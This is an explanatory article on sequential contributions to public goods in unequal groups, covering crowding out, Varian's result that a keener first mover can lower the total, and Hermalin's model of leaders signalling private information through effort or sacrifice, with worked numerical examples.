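# Sequential contributions and leadership by example in unequal groups

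## What does it mean to contribute first in an unequal group?

In economics, leadership by example means paying first towards something the whole group will share, so that the other members see the payment before they decide what to pay. The leader cannot order anyone to follow and can influence them only through the payment. Researchers study how the other members respond. Their findings differ, partly because groups differ and partly because economists have used the same term for two rather different games.

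Suppose a refinery, a boatyard and a bakery stand on the same stretch of river and need a flood wall. The refinery is much richer than the other two, and it announces its payment first. The owners of the boatyard and the bakery might then pay more than they otherwise would, because they take the payment as evidence that the danger is serious or feel that they ought to do their part. Or they might pay less, because much of the wall will be built whether or not they contribute.

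The wall is a public good, so it benefits every member of the group, whether or not that member helped pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out the two properties economists usually require. The wall is non-rival, because keeping the bakery's cellar dry takes nothing away from the boatyard's, and non-excludable, because nobody can build it to protect only two of the three plots. Non-excludability makes free riding possible, which means giving little or nothing and relying on what others contribute.

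### Why a follower might give less

In this illustration, each course of the wall costs €100,000. The first course saves the boatyard €170,000 in expected flood damage, the second €150,000, the third €130,000, the fourth €110,000 and the fifth €90,000. Alone, the boatyard would therefore pay for four courses. That €400,000 is its stand-alone contribution, the amount a member would give if nobody else gave anything. The bakery has less to lose. Its savings start at €130,000 and fall by €20,000 with each course, so alone it would pay for two.

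If the refinery goes first and pays for one course, the boatyard does best to add three. If the refinery pays for three, the boatyard adds one, and if it pays for four or more, the boatyard adds nothing. A player's best response is the contribution that serves it best given what the others contribute. The boatyard's best response is four courses minus whatever the others have paid for, or zero if they have paid for more than four. The bakery gives nothing in any of these cases, because the wall always ends up higher than the two courses it would pay for on its own.

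This is crowding out, in which followers give less because the leader gave more. It is complete here because the boatyard gives one euro less for each euro the refinery gives, up to €400,000, so the wall stays at four courses. A fifth course would save the boatyard €90,000 and the bakery €50,000, together well over its cost, but neither will pay for it alone.

Crowding out can be less severe than this. A boatyard that saves money because the refinery has paid is in effect a little richer, and may spend part of the saving on a higher wall. If so, it cuts its own payment by less than the refinery gave, and the total rises. Evidence on public spending also points to weak crowding out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies of American public radio found that a dollar from government reduced private giving by 12 to 19 cents. Government money is only a rough proxy for a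 neighbour's gift, though, because donors have already helped to fund it through their taxes.

The opposite response is crowding in, where followers give more because the leader gave more. The boatyard's figures could not produce it, because it requires a follower who cares about fairness or learns something from the leader's payment, or a wall that is useless until it reaches a certain height.

The order of payment matters when the firms that pay later can see what was paid earlier. If the three firms submit their contributions in sealed envelopes, the game is simultaneous, even if the refinery sealed its envelope a month early. The usual prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of contributions in which each is a best response to the others. If the refinery pays openly before the others decide, the game is sequential, the refinery is the first mover (or leader), and the prediction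 must be stricter than Nash equilibrium.

To see why, imagine that the boatyard's owner vows to pay nothing whatever the refinery does. A refinery that believed this might pay for the whole wall. But if the refinery pays nothing, the owner does better to pay for the first course, which costs €100,000 and saves €170,000, so the vow isn't credible. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such vows because it requires each player to do what is best from that point on, whatever has happened before. One finds it by starting at the end, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003) call backward induction in *Game Theory*. Here that means working out what the boatyard and the bakery would do after every possible payment by the refinery, then finding which payment gives the refinery the best result.

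In this example, the refinery's first €400,000 would add nothing to the wall, so it will pay either nothing or more than €400,000. Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, showed that two members with this kind of best response can end up with less of the public good when they pay in sequence than when they pay simultaneously.

### Four kinds of inequality

Members of a group can differ in wealth, in how much they gain from the public good, in what it costs them to contribute, and in what they know. Calling the refinery "much richer" therefore leaves out most of the relevant facts. In real groups, several of these differences tend to occur together, and treating them as one thing causes a good deal of confusion.

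Wealth may matter less than one would expect. The calculation above didn't use the boatyard's bank balance. Varian also assumes in his basic model that each member can comfortably afford its stand-alone contribution, and then drops wealth from the equations. Wealth starts to matter when a poor member runs out of money before giving as much as it would like, or when richer members want more of everything, including walls.

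In that model, a member's stand-alone contribution depends on how much it benefits rather than how rich it is. The refinery's would be large if its tanks stood at the water's edge, where each course saves it a great deal, but very small if they stood on a hill, even though the refinery would be just as rich.

Members can also differ in how much a contribution costs them. The refinery may own earth-moving machines that let it build a course of the wall for €60,000, while its neighbours would pay €100,000. Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, vary only the return from the public good and keep the cost of contributing the same for every member. High productivity is closely related to low cost, since the same money builds more wall when it comes from a more productive member.

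Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, varied wealth and productivity separately in experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In one set of treatments, pairs played repeatedly for a reward that grew in proportion to their contributions. They gave about 70% of their money when the partners were equal, when they differed only in productivity, and when the richer partner was more productive. They gave about 55% when the richer partner was less productive. In another set, the pair earned a fixed reward only if its contributions reached a threshold, and there unequal wealth reduced the total payoff whichever partner was more productive. These results suggest that inequality has no single effect on giving. Both partners chose simultaneously, however, so the experiments did not test the effect of contributing first.

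Information differs from the other three because the leader's payment can change it. Suppose only the refinery employs a hydrologist. The neighbours might then infer from a large payment that the river is more dangerous than they thought. But the refinery might be trying to mislead them, since it gains whenever they pay more. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader with such a reason to mislead can still get rational people to follow voluntarily.

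### Two games under one name

In the flood-wall example, each extra unit of protection is worth less than the last, so a self-interested follower gives less after a large first gift. Most laboratory experiments use a different game, in which every unit of the public good is worth the same.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used a standard version of this linear public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and divides them between a private account and a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the player who gave it. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ, that player earns

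20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

The marginal per capita return of 0.4 is what each member earns from one token given to the public good. A player who gives a token loses 0.6, but the four members together earn 1.6, so the group gains 0.6.

| Who gives all 20 tokens | Each giver earns | Each non-giver earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |
| The leader only | 8 | 28 | 92 |
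| Three of the four | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |

If the leader contributes all 20 tokens and the other two members contribute nothing, a follower earns 28 tokens by keeping everything and 16 by contributing everything. If the leader also contributes nothing, the follower earns 20 or 8. Contributing everything lowers the follower's earnings by 12 tokens in both cases, so a self-interested follower contributes nothing whatever the leader does. A self-interested leader who anticipates this also contributes nothing.

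Even when benefits are unequal, members lose by contributing as long as their return on each token is below one. Yu and Kocher set this return at 0.4 for two members of each group and 0.8 for the other two, so even the high-benefit members lose 0.2 on each token they give. In this design, the leader gives first, and the other three see the amount and then choose simultaneously. The payoff formula is the same as without a leader.

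Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, give the contrast between the two games as a reason for their own experiment, which uses diminishing returns. In the linear game, a selfish follower contributes nothing whatever the leader gives, so the self-interested crowding out that Varian described cannot occur. If followers in a single round give more after a generous leader, they must be motivated by something other than their own earnings. With diminishing returns, a leader's generosity gives followers a selfish reason to contribute less and a fairness reason to contribute more, and the experimenter observes the net effect. Followers copying their leader in a linear game is therefore no evidence against Varian's prediction, which applies to the game with diminishing returns.

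### Followers who match

Many people give more when others give more, even at a cost to themselves. Economists call this conditional cooperation, and Fischbacher and colleagues measured it directly. They asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table of how many tokens they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20. Each student also named a single unconditional contribution. A die then picked one member of each group whose table would count, while the other three gave their unconditional contributions. The chosen member was in effect a follower, moving last and knowing what the others had given. The students played only once, so they had no reputation to build.

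Of the 44 participants, 22 gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen chose to give nothing, however much the others gave. Six raised their contribution until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then lowered it again, and three fitted none of these patterns. Even the 22 conditional cooperators tended to favour themselves. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and fewer than 12% of their entries exceeded what the others had given. The sample was small, and the participants were equals responding to an average. A single visible leader may affect people differently. Still, the results give a leader some reason to hope that followers will imitate the example, but also to expect that they will give less.

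It is less clear what matching means in an unequal group. If the refinery pays €1 million, the bakery could match it by paying the same sum, the same share of its revenue, or the same share of what the wall saves it. Wang and colleagues point out that richer players may favour equal sums while poorer ones favour equal proportions. Yu and Kocher describe a similar disagreement where benefits differ. Members who gain a lot regard equal contributions as the norm, while members who gain little want everyone to end up with equal earnings. Two owners could therefore both be sincere conditional cooperators and still disagree about how much they should contribute after the refinery pays.

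People also dislike being taken advantage of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes an aversion to being the "sucker" on whose contributions others ride, strong enough to stop some people from contributing even when doing so would repay its cost. First movers are unusually exposed to this because they give their money before they know what anyone else will do.

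### Payments and promises

The models assume that exposure. In Varian's game, the early member commits to a contribution and cannot change it afterwards, whereas the refinery, as described so far, has only made an announcement.

If the refinery can revise the figure later, the reasoning above is weaker for both low and high announcements. If it announces that it will pay nothing, hoping that the boatyard will build the four courses, the boatyard's owner may suspect that a refinery with tanks at the water's edge will offer money once it sees a bare riverbank, and may decide to wait. If it announces €1 million, it could trim the sum to €600,000 once the neighbours have paid, and neighbours who foresee this will treat the announcement with caution. The effect of an announcement therefore depends on how hard it would be for the refinery to go back on its word. A press release is easy to abandon,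 a signed building contract is harder, and concrete that has been poured can't be taken back.

Experimenters have also studied commitments that bind other players as well as the one who makes them. Kurzban et al. (2001) describe work by Chen and Komorita in which players first pledged a fraction of their money. In one condition, a pledge bound the whole group to give the same amount, which protected those who pledged from free riders, and contributions reached as much as 73% of what players had. A leader by example lacks this protection because its payment binds only itself, so the boatyard and the bakery can still give nothing.

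## Why can moving first lower the total contributed?

A member who moves first can refuse to contribute. If the refusal is final, the others must fund the public good themselves, and they will fund only as much of it as they want. When the member who refuses is the one who wanted the most, the group ends up with less than if everyone had chosen at once.

In the flood-wall example, suppose the refinery's tanks stand at the water's edge and it would pay for seven courses on its own. The fifth course saves it €250,000, the sixth €190,000 and the seventh €130,000. If the firms contribute by sealed envelope, the refinery pays for all seven. The boatyard wants only four, so any money it put in would go towards courses that save it less than they cost.

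If the refinery pays openly and first, the boatyard will only top the wall up to four courses, so the refinery must pay for all seven to get three extra ones. That would cost €700,000, but the extra three would save it only €570,000, so it gives nothing and the wall stops at four courses.

### The two-person model

Varian works this out for two members. Member *i* has wealth *w*ᵢ, gives *g*ᵢ and keeps the rest. The amount of the public good is *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂, and the member's payoff is

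*u*ᵢ(*G*) + *w*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ.

Here *u*ᵢ(*G*) is what the public good is worth to member *i*, measured in money. It rises with *G*, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Since a unit costs 1, a member acting alone keeps giving until the next unit would be worth exactly 1. That point is the stand-alone contribution, written *ĝ*ᵢ:

*u*ᵢ′(*ĝ*ᵢ) = 1.

A member with a larger *ĝ* values the good more, in the sense that matters here. Like the boatyard, the second member only tops the total up to its own stand-alone amount, so after seeing *g*₁ it gives

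max{*ĝ*₂ − *g*₁, 0}.

Suppose member 1 values the good more, and the two choose simultaneously. The total cannot settle below *ĝ*₁, because member 1 would gain by adding to it. Nor can it settle above *ĝ*₁, because the last unit would then be worth less than 1 to both members and whoever paid for it would rather have kept the money. So the total is *ĝ*₁, the larger of the two stand-alone amounts. Member 2 values the last unit at less than 1 and gives nothing. Member 1 pays for everything. (If the two stand-alone amounts are equal, the members can divide the cost in any way, but the total is still the same.)

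When member 1 goes first, each unit it gives below *ĝ*₂ replaces a unit the follower would have given. The total stays at *ĝ*₂ while the leader gives more, so the leader's best gift in this range is zero. If the leader gives more than *ĝ*₂, the follower gives nothing, and the leader's best gift is its stand-alone amount, *ĝ*₁. The leader therefore chooses between giving nothing, for a payoff of *u*₁(*ĝ*₂), and giving *ĝ*₁, for a payoff of *u*₁(*ĝ*₁) − *ĝ*₁.

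If the member who values the good less goes first, that member gives nothing. To make the follower give nothing, the leader would have to contribute at least the follower's stand-alone amount, which is more than this leader would pay. The follower instead gives that amount, the larger of the two stand-alone amounts, and the total is the same as in simultaneous play. So in this version of the model, the total can fall only when the member who values the good more leads.

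### How much more the leader has to want it

Whether the total falls depends on how different the two members are. Varian illustrates this with *u*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ ln *G*, where a larger *a*ᵢ means the member values the good more. The next unit is worth *a*ᵢ/*G*, which equals 1 when *G* = *a*ᵢ, so the stand-alone contribution is *a*ᵢ. The table shows the position of a leader with *a*₁ = 10 facing a follower with a value of either 5 or 3. The payoffs leave out the leader's wealth, which is the same in every row.

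| Leader gives | Total, follower's value 5 | Leader's payoff | Total, follower's value 3 | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 16.1 | 3 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 14.1 | 3 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.1 | 5 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 7 | 12.5 | 7 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.0 | 10 | 13.0 |
| 12 | 12 | 12.8 | 12 | 12.8 |

If the follower has a value of 5, the leader does best by giving nothing, and the total falls from 10 to 5. A follower with a value of 3 would contribute too little for the leader to rely on, so the leader gives 10, and the total is 10 in either order.

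The dividing line is easy to find. The leader prefers to give nothing when

*a*₁ ln *a*₂ > *a*₁ ln *a*₁ − *a*₁.

Dividing by *a*₁ and rearranging gives ln(*a*₁/*a*₂) < 1, or *a*₁/*a*₂ < *e*, where *e* is about 2.72. A leader who values the good more than the follower does, but less than 2.72 times as much, leaves the follower to provide it. Varian sets the leader's value at 1 and gets the equivalent result that the leader contributes only if the follower's value is below 1/*e*, about 0.37.

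With values of 10 and 5, the leader gains about 3.1 compared with simultaneous play. The follower loses about 8.5, because it now pays for a good it used to get free and gets half as much of it. Simultaneous play was no triumph either. The two members together value the next unit at 15/*G*, so they would do best with a total of 15. They get 10 if they choose simultaneously and 5 if the keener member leads. (A different game that Varian proposes, in which members subsidise one another's gifts, reaches the full amount.)

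The threshold of 2.72 is specific to the logarithmic payoff, but other payoffs produce similar thresholds. Gächter and colleagues designed two versions of the game, one on each side of such a threshold. Each player starts with 17 tokens, and each token kept is worth 50 points. As the only contributor, the player who benefits more from the public good would give 15 tokens, and in one version the other player would give 6. If the high beneficiary moves first in that version, it should give nothing, because it then earns 1,340 points rather than the 1,150 it would earn by giving 15. The total should drop from 15 tokens to 6, and the low beneficiary's earnings should fall from 1,555 points to 890.

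In the second version, the low beneficiary's returns are smaller, and it would give only 2 tokens if it were the sole contributor. By the same payoff formula, a high beneficiary that gave nothing would earn about 1,025 points, less than the 1,150 from giving 15 tokens. It should therefore give the 15 tokens itself even when it leads. More inequality in benefits removes the predicted harm because the low beneficiary would give too little for the leader to gain from free riding.

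### The theorem for other preferences

In the model so far, an extra euro of wealth never changes what anybody wants to give. Varian drops this restriction in his main theorem and lets each member's payoff be any well-behaved function *u*ᵢ(*G*, *x*ᵢ) of the public good *G* and the member's private spending *x*ᵢ. His main condition is that members want more of both as they get richer.

Crowding out is partial when later contributors reduce their gifts by less than the first gift increases. A boatyard, for example, might spend part of what it saves on a higher wall. In that case, a larger first gift always produces a larger total.

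Under these conditions, the leader never gives more when it goes first than it would in simultaneous play, and the sequential total is never larger than the simultaneous total. The two totals can be equal, as they are in the case with values of 10 and 3. People who cite the result sometimes confuse it with the stronger claim that the sequential total is always smaller. The abstract of the 1990 paper also uses the stronger wording, "always results in less", although the corollary that Varian proves has "less than or equal to". In the abstract of a 1994 version, Varian writes only that less "may be supplied" when the member who likes the good most goes first.

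A leader who gives first gives no more than it would in simultaneous play. Suppose it gave more. The follower, seeing the larger gift, would give no more than its simultaneous amount. In the simultaneous game, the leader could have given this larger amount while the follower gave at least as much, but it preferred to give less. Giving more first would therefore leave it worse off than in the simultaneous game. The leader can avoid this by giving its simultaneous amount first and letting the follower respond, which always produces the simultaneous outcome. Since a smaller first gift never produces a larger total, the total cannot be larger either.

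If both members give something in simultaneous play, the leader strictly prefers to give less when it moves first. At its simultaneous amount, the last unit it gives is worth just what it costs, so a slight cut by itself leaves the leader almost no worse off. When the leader moves first, the follower also responds to the cut by giving more, which makes the leader better off overall.

Romano and Yildirim (2005), in *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, state this in a form that covers many other games. A leader who benefits from the follower's contribution gives less than they would if both moved at the same time when a larger first gift would make the follower give less, and more when it would make the follower give more.

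### When one member is simply richer

The general model allows for members with the same tastes but different wealth. The following calculation applies it to two members who have 100 between them, each with the payoff √(*xG*). With this payoff, a member wants to split its resources equally between private spending and the public good.

Suppose the follower has wealth *w* and the leader has given *g*. The follower behaves as if it had *w* + *g* and wanted half of that as public good. The leader has already provided *g*, so the follower adds (*w* + *g*)/2 − *g* = (*w* − *g*)/2, or nothing if *g* is larger than *w*. While the follower is still giving, each extra unit from the leader therefore reduces the follower's contribution by half a unit.

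If the members choose simultaneously and both give, each spends as much on itself as the two together put into the public good. The 100 units therefore divide into three equal parts, and the total contributed is 33.3. If one member starts with less than 33.3, it gives nothing and the other gives half its wealth.

| Wealth (rich/poor) | Simultaneous total | Rich member first | Poor member first |
|---|---|---|---|
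| 60/40 | 33.3 | 25 | 30 |
| 70/30 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| 72/28 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

With a 60/40 split, the rich member gives 26.7 and the poor member gives 6.7 when both contribute at the same time. When the rich member moves first, it gives only 10. The poor member makes up part of the difference by giving 15, but the total still drops by a quarter.

At this split, letting the poor member lead also lowers the total, but by less than letting the rich member lead. The poor member gives nothing, and the rich member raises its gift from 26.7 to 30, which replaces only half of what the poor member would have given in simultaneous play. The rule that a less eager leader does not lower the total therefore fails when wealth affects what members want and both would have given in simultaneous play.

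With a 70/30 split, the rich member contributes 35 in simultaneous play and the poor member contributes nothing. If the rich member moves first, it can give 20 and get the poor member to add 5, so the total falls from 35 to 25. Leading raises the rich member's payoff by only about 1%, from 35 to 35.4, and lowers the poor member's by about 23%, from 32.4 to 25.

The problem disappears two percentage points further on. As in the simpler model, a rich leader can either share the cost with the follower or pay all of it.

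If the leader shares the bill, it ends up with 50 for itself and 25 of the public good, a payoff of √(50 × 25), or about 35.4. The exact split of wealth doesn't affect this payoff while both members contribute, because small redistributions leave the total contributed unchanged. If the leader pays for everything, it divides its wealth equally between itself and the public good, and its payoff is half its wealth. This exceeds 35.4 once the leader holds about 71% of the total wealth. At that point, the leader does better by paying for everything, and the public good jumps from 25 to more than 35.

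Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka (2018), in *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, solve a closely related model and also find that the simultaneous total is never smaller than the sequential one, however income is divided. With equal tastes of the kind used here, their formula would have the leader start paying for everything when it holds 75% of the income, the point at which the follower's contribution falls to zero. But the leader switches earlier, at about 71%, because it is already better off paying for everything itself.

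Near the switch, the poor member may even gain by giving money away. Suppose the split is 70/30, the rich member will lead, and the poor member unconditionally gives it 2 units beforehand. The split is now 72/28, and the rich member pays for the whole public good. The poor member's payoff rises from 25 to 31.7, and the rich member's from 35.4 to 36. In *Stackelberg leadership and transfers in private provision of public goods*, Konrad, Buchholz and Lommerud (1997) found that a follower may have reason to make such a transfer even if the leader is no better at producing the public good.

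### Who would pay most to go first?

Going first is an advantage in these games. Varian finds that if the members bid for it, the one who values the public good less bids more.

With the same values of 10 and 5, the keener member saves 10 units if it wins the first move, but the public good shrinks from 10 to 5, a loss worth 6.9 to this member. It would therefore bid up to 3.1 to move first. If the less keen member wins, it saves 5 units and gets a public good of 10 instead of 5, which is worth a further 3.5, so it would bid up to 8.5.

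The same reasoning works for any payoffs in the simpler model, provided the two members are similar enough for the keener one to free ride when it leads. By leading, the keener member saves *ĝ*₁ but loses the units of the good between *ĝ*₂ and *ĝ*₁. Each of these units is worth at least 1 to it, so the loss is at least *ĝ*₁ − *ĝ*₂ and its bid can't exceed *ĝ*₂. The less keen member saves *ĝ*₂ and gains extra units of the good, so its bid is always above *ĝ*₂. It bids more because free riding is worth more when the other member provides more.

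The auction therefore makes the less keen member lead, which keeps the total the same as when both members contribute at the same time. Varian also recommends this order to anyone who wants the larger total. The sum of the two members' payoffs is higher too, at 24.5 compared with 19.1 when the keener member leads, again leaving out wealth.

In Itaya and colleagues' model, each of two members announces whether it wants to lead or follow, and they give simultaneously if their announcements match. Members with similar incomes both want to lead, so they give simultaneously, which produces a larger total than moving in turn. When incomes are moderately unequal, the poorer member wants to lead and the richer one is indifferent, because it will pay for everything either way. When incomes are extremely unequal, the order makes no difference to either member.

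That result is fairly reassuring, since the harmful order does not arise, but it may not be robust. In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Nosenzo and Sefton (2009) studied the same question in the simpler model, where wealth plays no part. They predict a favourable order under one standard way of modelling members' commitment, in which each member chooses when to move and the other sees that choice, but a harmful order when commitment is modelled differently.

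### A first mover that has to guess

All these leaders know exactly how the follower will respond. Varian also considers a leader who knows only the probabilities of the follower's possible stand-alone amounts. The follower doesn't need to know anything about the leader, because it sees the leader's gift and responds to that.

An extra unit from the leader raises the total only if the follower has already dropped out. If the follower's stand-alone amount is larger than the leader's gift, the extra unit merely replaces one that the follower would have given. Let *F*(*g*) be the probability that the follower's stand-alone amount is below *g*. A leader that gives anything at all then stops where

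*u*₁′(*g*) × *F*(*g*) = 1.

At the leader's own stand-alone amount, *u*₁′ equals 1. If there is any chance that the follower wants more than that amount, *F* is below 1, so the leader does better by giving less and may give nothing.

Suppose the leader's value is 10 in the logarithmic example, and there is an 80% chance that the follower would give 1 unit alone and a 20% chance that it would give 20. The leader's condition becomes 0.8 × 10/*g* = 1, so it gives 8. If it had known that the follower would give only 1 alone, it would have given 10. The leader gives 2 units less because the follower might be willing to give 20, and there is an 80% chance that this lowers the total by 2.

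Uncertainty does not always lower the leader's gift, though. A leader that knew the follower would give 20 would give nothing, whereas the uncertain leader gives 8.

This result also does not show that sequential play does worse when members are uncertain. Varian compares an uncertain leader with one that knows the follower's tastes. He does not compare sequential with simultaneous play when neither member knows how much the other values the good. Bag and Roy (2008), in *On Sequential and Simultaneous Contributions under Incomplete Information*, make that comparison and find conditions under which the expected total is higher when members move in sequence, even though early givers can still free ride on later ones. Their model is otherwise standard, in that members care only about the total and their own money, and the good needs no minimum amount to be useful.

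Shi, Fabrizi and Lippert (2025), in *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, consider a fund-raiser who can reveal each gift as it comes in or keep it secret. Secrecy is better at discouraging free riding by donors who place a low value on the good, and disclosure is better at discouraging it by those who place a high value on it. The fund-raiser should therefore disclose gifts if high values are common or far above low ones, and otherwise keep them secret. So the ranking of the two games is certain only when members know one another's tastes. Otherwise, it depends on the mix of donors.

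### What the result depends on

In Varian's game, the first mover contributes only once, so the second mover can treat that contribution as final. At the 60/40 split, the rich leader gives 10 and expects the poor member to add 15. But if the poor member did add 15, the leader would want to raise its own gift to 22.5. If the leader were free to do so, the poor member would have no reason to believe that 10 was final.

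Romano and Yildirim analyse a game with two rounds in which members can add to their earlier gifts but can't withdraw them. In the standard public goods case, the outcome is the same as when everyone gives simultaneously, so the leader has no advantage and the total is no lower.

In Varian's model, moving first can lower the total because the leader can credibly refuse to give more later. An ordinary down payment doesn't commit the leader to that. A refinery can't take back concrete it has poured, but it can always pour more. A leader could make the refusal credible by spending its money on something else first. Itaya and colleagues cite earlier work by Konrad, who argued that people may have a strategic reason to spend on themselves early, so that they are poor when it is time to contribute and can rely on richer members.

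The follower must also be willing to contribute after the leader has refused. A purely self-interested follower is, because it prefers a smaller total to none, but a little resentment could change the outcome. With values of 10 and 5, a follower left to contribute alone does best by giving 5. If it gave a little under 3.7 instead, its payoff would fall by only about 0.2, but the leader would have been better off contributing the full 10. A leader that expected this reaction would contribute the full 10, and the follower's payoff would rise by about 8.5. The threat fails in the model only because a self-interested follower would not give up even 0.2 to carry it out.

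Contributions must also substitute for one another, as they do when each part of the wall is equally useful whoever paid for it. If the refinery's stretch of wall and the boatyard's stretch each did little good until the other was finished, a large payment by the refinery would make the boatyard's payment more worthwhile. Under Romano and Yildirim's rule, the leader then gives more than it would if both chose at the same time.

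Finally, members in the basic model know what the public good is worth to them. The boatyard's owner already knows how dangerous the river is, so they learn nothing from a large payment by the refinery and subtract it from the cost of four courses. An owner who had no flood forecast but knew that the refinery had one might conclude from the same payment that four courses were too few.

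## How can a better-informed leader get others to do more?

A leader who knows more than the followers can persuade them to do more by working harder than self-interest would normally justify. Just telling them what the leader knows usually doesn't persuade them.

Suppose the refinery, the boatyard and the bakery want to dredge the river so that larger boats can reach them. Every load of silt they remove brings in the same extra income, θ (theta), which the three share equally. Only the refinery has paid for a survey and knows θ. It wants the others to think θ is high, since it receives a third of the income from each load they remove and bears none of their costs. It would therefore announce a high θ whatever the survey showed. The other owners know this, so they would ignore the announcement.

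Hermalin posed this question, and *Leadership and Economic Theory* (Wallis, Dollery and Ho, 2002) describes his two solutions. The leader can set an example by working hard where the others can see it, or sacrifice something of value by giving it to them. Either can serve as a signal, an action that reveals private information because it would not have been worth taking if the information had been different.

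### A survey with two possible results

Suppose θ is either 3 or 6, in thousands of euros, and removing *x* loads costs a firm *x*²/2. Each further load costs more than the last, perhaps because the crew has to work evenings. A firm that receives a third of θ does best to remove θ/3 loads, which is one load if θ is 3 and two if θ is 6.

The refinery dredges first, where the others can see it. If θ is 3 and it removes one load, the others conclude that θ is low and remove one each. The refinery's share of the income is 3 and its cost is 0.5, so it earns 2.5. If removing two loads convinced the others that θ is 6, they would remove two each, and the refinery would earn 6 − 2 = 4. It would therefore remove two loads even when θ is low, so the others can't infer from two loads that θ is 6.

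Removing three loads is just enough to show that θ is high. A refinery with a low θ would earn 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 if it removed three and the others took θ to be high, so it gains nothing by pretending. A refinery with a high θ earns 9.5 by removing three loads, compared with 6 if it removed two and the others took θ to be low. It therefore removes three, and the others infer that θ is high and remove two each. In this separating equilibrium, the leader's action depends on what the leader knows, so followers can infer that information from the action.

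There are other equilibria. If the two values of θ are equally likely, the refinery might remove one load whatever θ is, while the others treat any other amount as a sign that θ is low. Neither type of refinery would then gain by removing a different amount. But the others' belief would be hard to defend. When θ is low, the refinery would lose by removing two and a half loads even if this convinced everyone that θ was high, so owners who saw it remove that much would have good reason to conclude that θ is high. The theory of leading by example concentrates on separating equilibria.

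### When θ can take any value

Zhou (2012), in *Economics of Leadership and Hierarchy*, sets out the same three-member game with θ free to take any value from zero upwards. Suppose the followers expect the leader to supply *k*θ, for some number *k*. When they see an effort of *x*, they infer that θ is *x*/*k*, and each supplies a third of that, or *x*/(3*k*). The leader's payoff is then

(θ/3) × (*x* + 2*x*/(3*k*)) − *x*²/2.

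The first part is the leader's share of the income from its own effort and that of its two followers. The payoff is highest when

*x* = (θ/3) × (1 + 2/(3*k*)).

For the followers' expectation to be correct, this must equal *k*θ. Dividing both sides by θ gives *k* = 1/3 + 2/(9*k*), and the positive solution is *k* = 2/3. The leader supplies 2θ/3, and each follower infers θ and supplies θ/3.

| | Leader's effort | Each follower's effort | Leader's payoff | Each follower's payoff | Group's payoff |
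|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | θ/3 | θ/3 | 0.278θ² | 0.278θ² | 5θ²/6 |
| Leader sets an example | 2θ/3 | θ/3 | 0.222θ² | 0.389θ² | θ² |
| Efficient effort | θ | θ | 0.5θ² | 0.5θ² | 3θ²/2 |

The followers work no harder than they would if they had read the survey themselves. The group's payoff rises from 5θ²/6 to θ² entirely because the leader works twice as hard. Each member receives only a third of what its effort produces, so everyone was working too little. The extra effort the leader puts in to be believed therefore also benefits the group.

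The followers' response can still look like imitation. They don't know θ, and each of them adds half a unit for every extra unit they see the leader contribute. An observer of many such groups would find that "the harder the leader works, the harder the followers work", as Hermalin writes in a line quoted by Wallis and colleagues.

On average, though, the leader's example doesn't get more work out of the followers. Suppose θ averages 6, with a standard deviation of 3. Followers who know only the average supply 2 each. Followers who can infer θ supply θ/3, which also averages 2. They work harder when effort is more productive and less hard when it is less productive, which makes the group better off. Its expected payoff is 32.5 if only the leader knows θ and all three move at once, 37.5 if everyone knows θ, and 45 if the leader sets an example. The averages are exactly equal only because of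 the cost formula, but in general an honest signal lowers followers' effort when the news is bad.

The leader sacrifices some of its own earnings to achieve this improvement. It earns less than its followers, and less than it would if everyone already knew θ. It would prefer to hand over the survey if it could do so in a form that nobody could doubt.

Wallis and colleagues object that the followers in Hermalin's model respond only to actions. Hermalin's examples include Martin Luther King leading civil rights marches from the front, but King's speeches moved people too. The objection is fair, and it would matter most in groups whose members care about the cause itself. But it doesn't undermine the model's logic, which explains how a leader can persuade people who discount everything the leader says. Whether people reason this way is a separate question, and in the experiment reported in *Leadership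 in Teams*, leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through signalling.

### Giving something up instead

Leading by sacrifice means persuading followers with a gift. Wallis and colleagues quote Hermalin's example of a team leader who buys pizza and coffee for members working evenings on a big project. The gift is worth giving only if the project's return is high enough.

In the three-member game, suppose the leader first gives the followers a sum of money, and then all three choose their efforts at the same time. If the followers believe θ is one unit higher, each supplies a third of a unit more effort. The leader receives a third of the extra income, or 2θ/9. To deter the leader from exaggerating θ, the gift must grow with θ at the same rate, so an honest leader gives θ²/9.

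A leader for whom θ is 6 therefore gives away 4. It would earn 10 in a group that knew θ, so the gift leaves it with 6. If it set an example instead, it would earn 8. The leader loses less by setting an example because the extra effort produces income, of which it keeps a third.

The group is also better off when the leader sets an example than when it makes a gift. A gift only moves money between members, so the group's payoff stays at 5θ²/6, the same as if everyone knew θ. That is still better on average than leaving the followers uninformed. If the leader instead destroyed the money to convince them, the group's payoff would fall by the amount destroyed, to about 0.72θ².

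### Leaders with large and small stakes

Members of real groups seldom have equal stakes. Let the leader's share of the income be *s*, with the followers dividing the rest. Followers who infer θ supply (1 − *s*)θ between them, however many there are. The calculation for three equal members then becomes

*k* = *s* + *s*(1 − *s*)/*k*,

which has the positive solution

*k* = [*s* + √(4*s* − 3*s*²)]/2.

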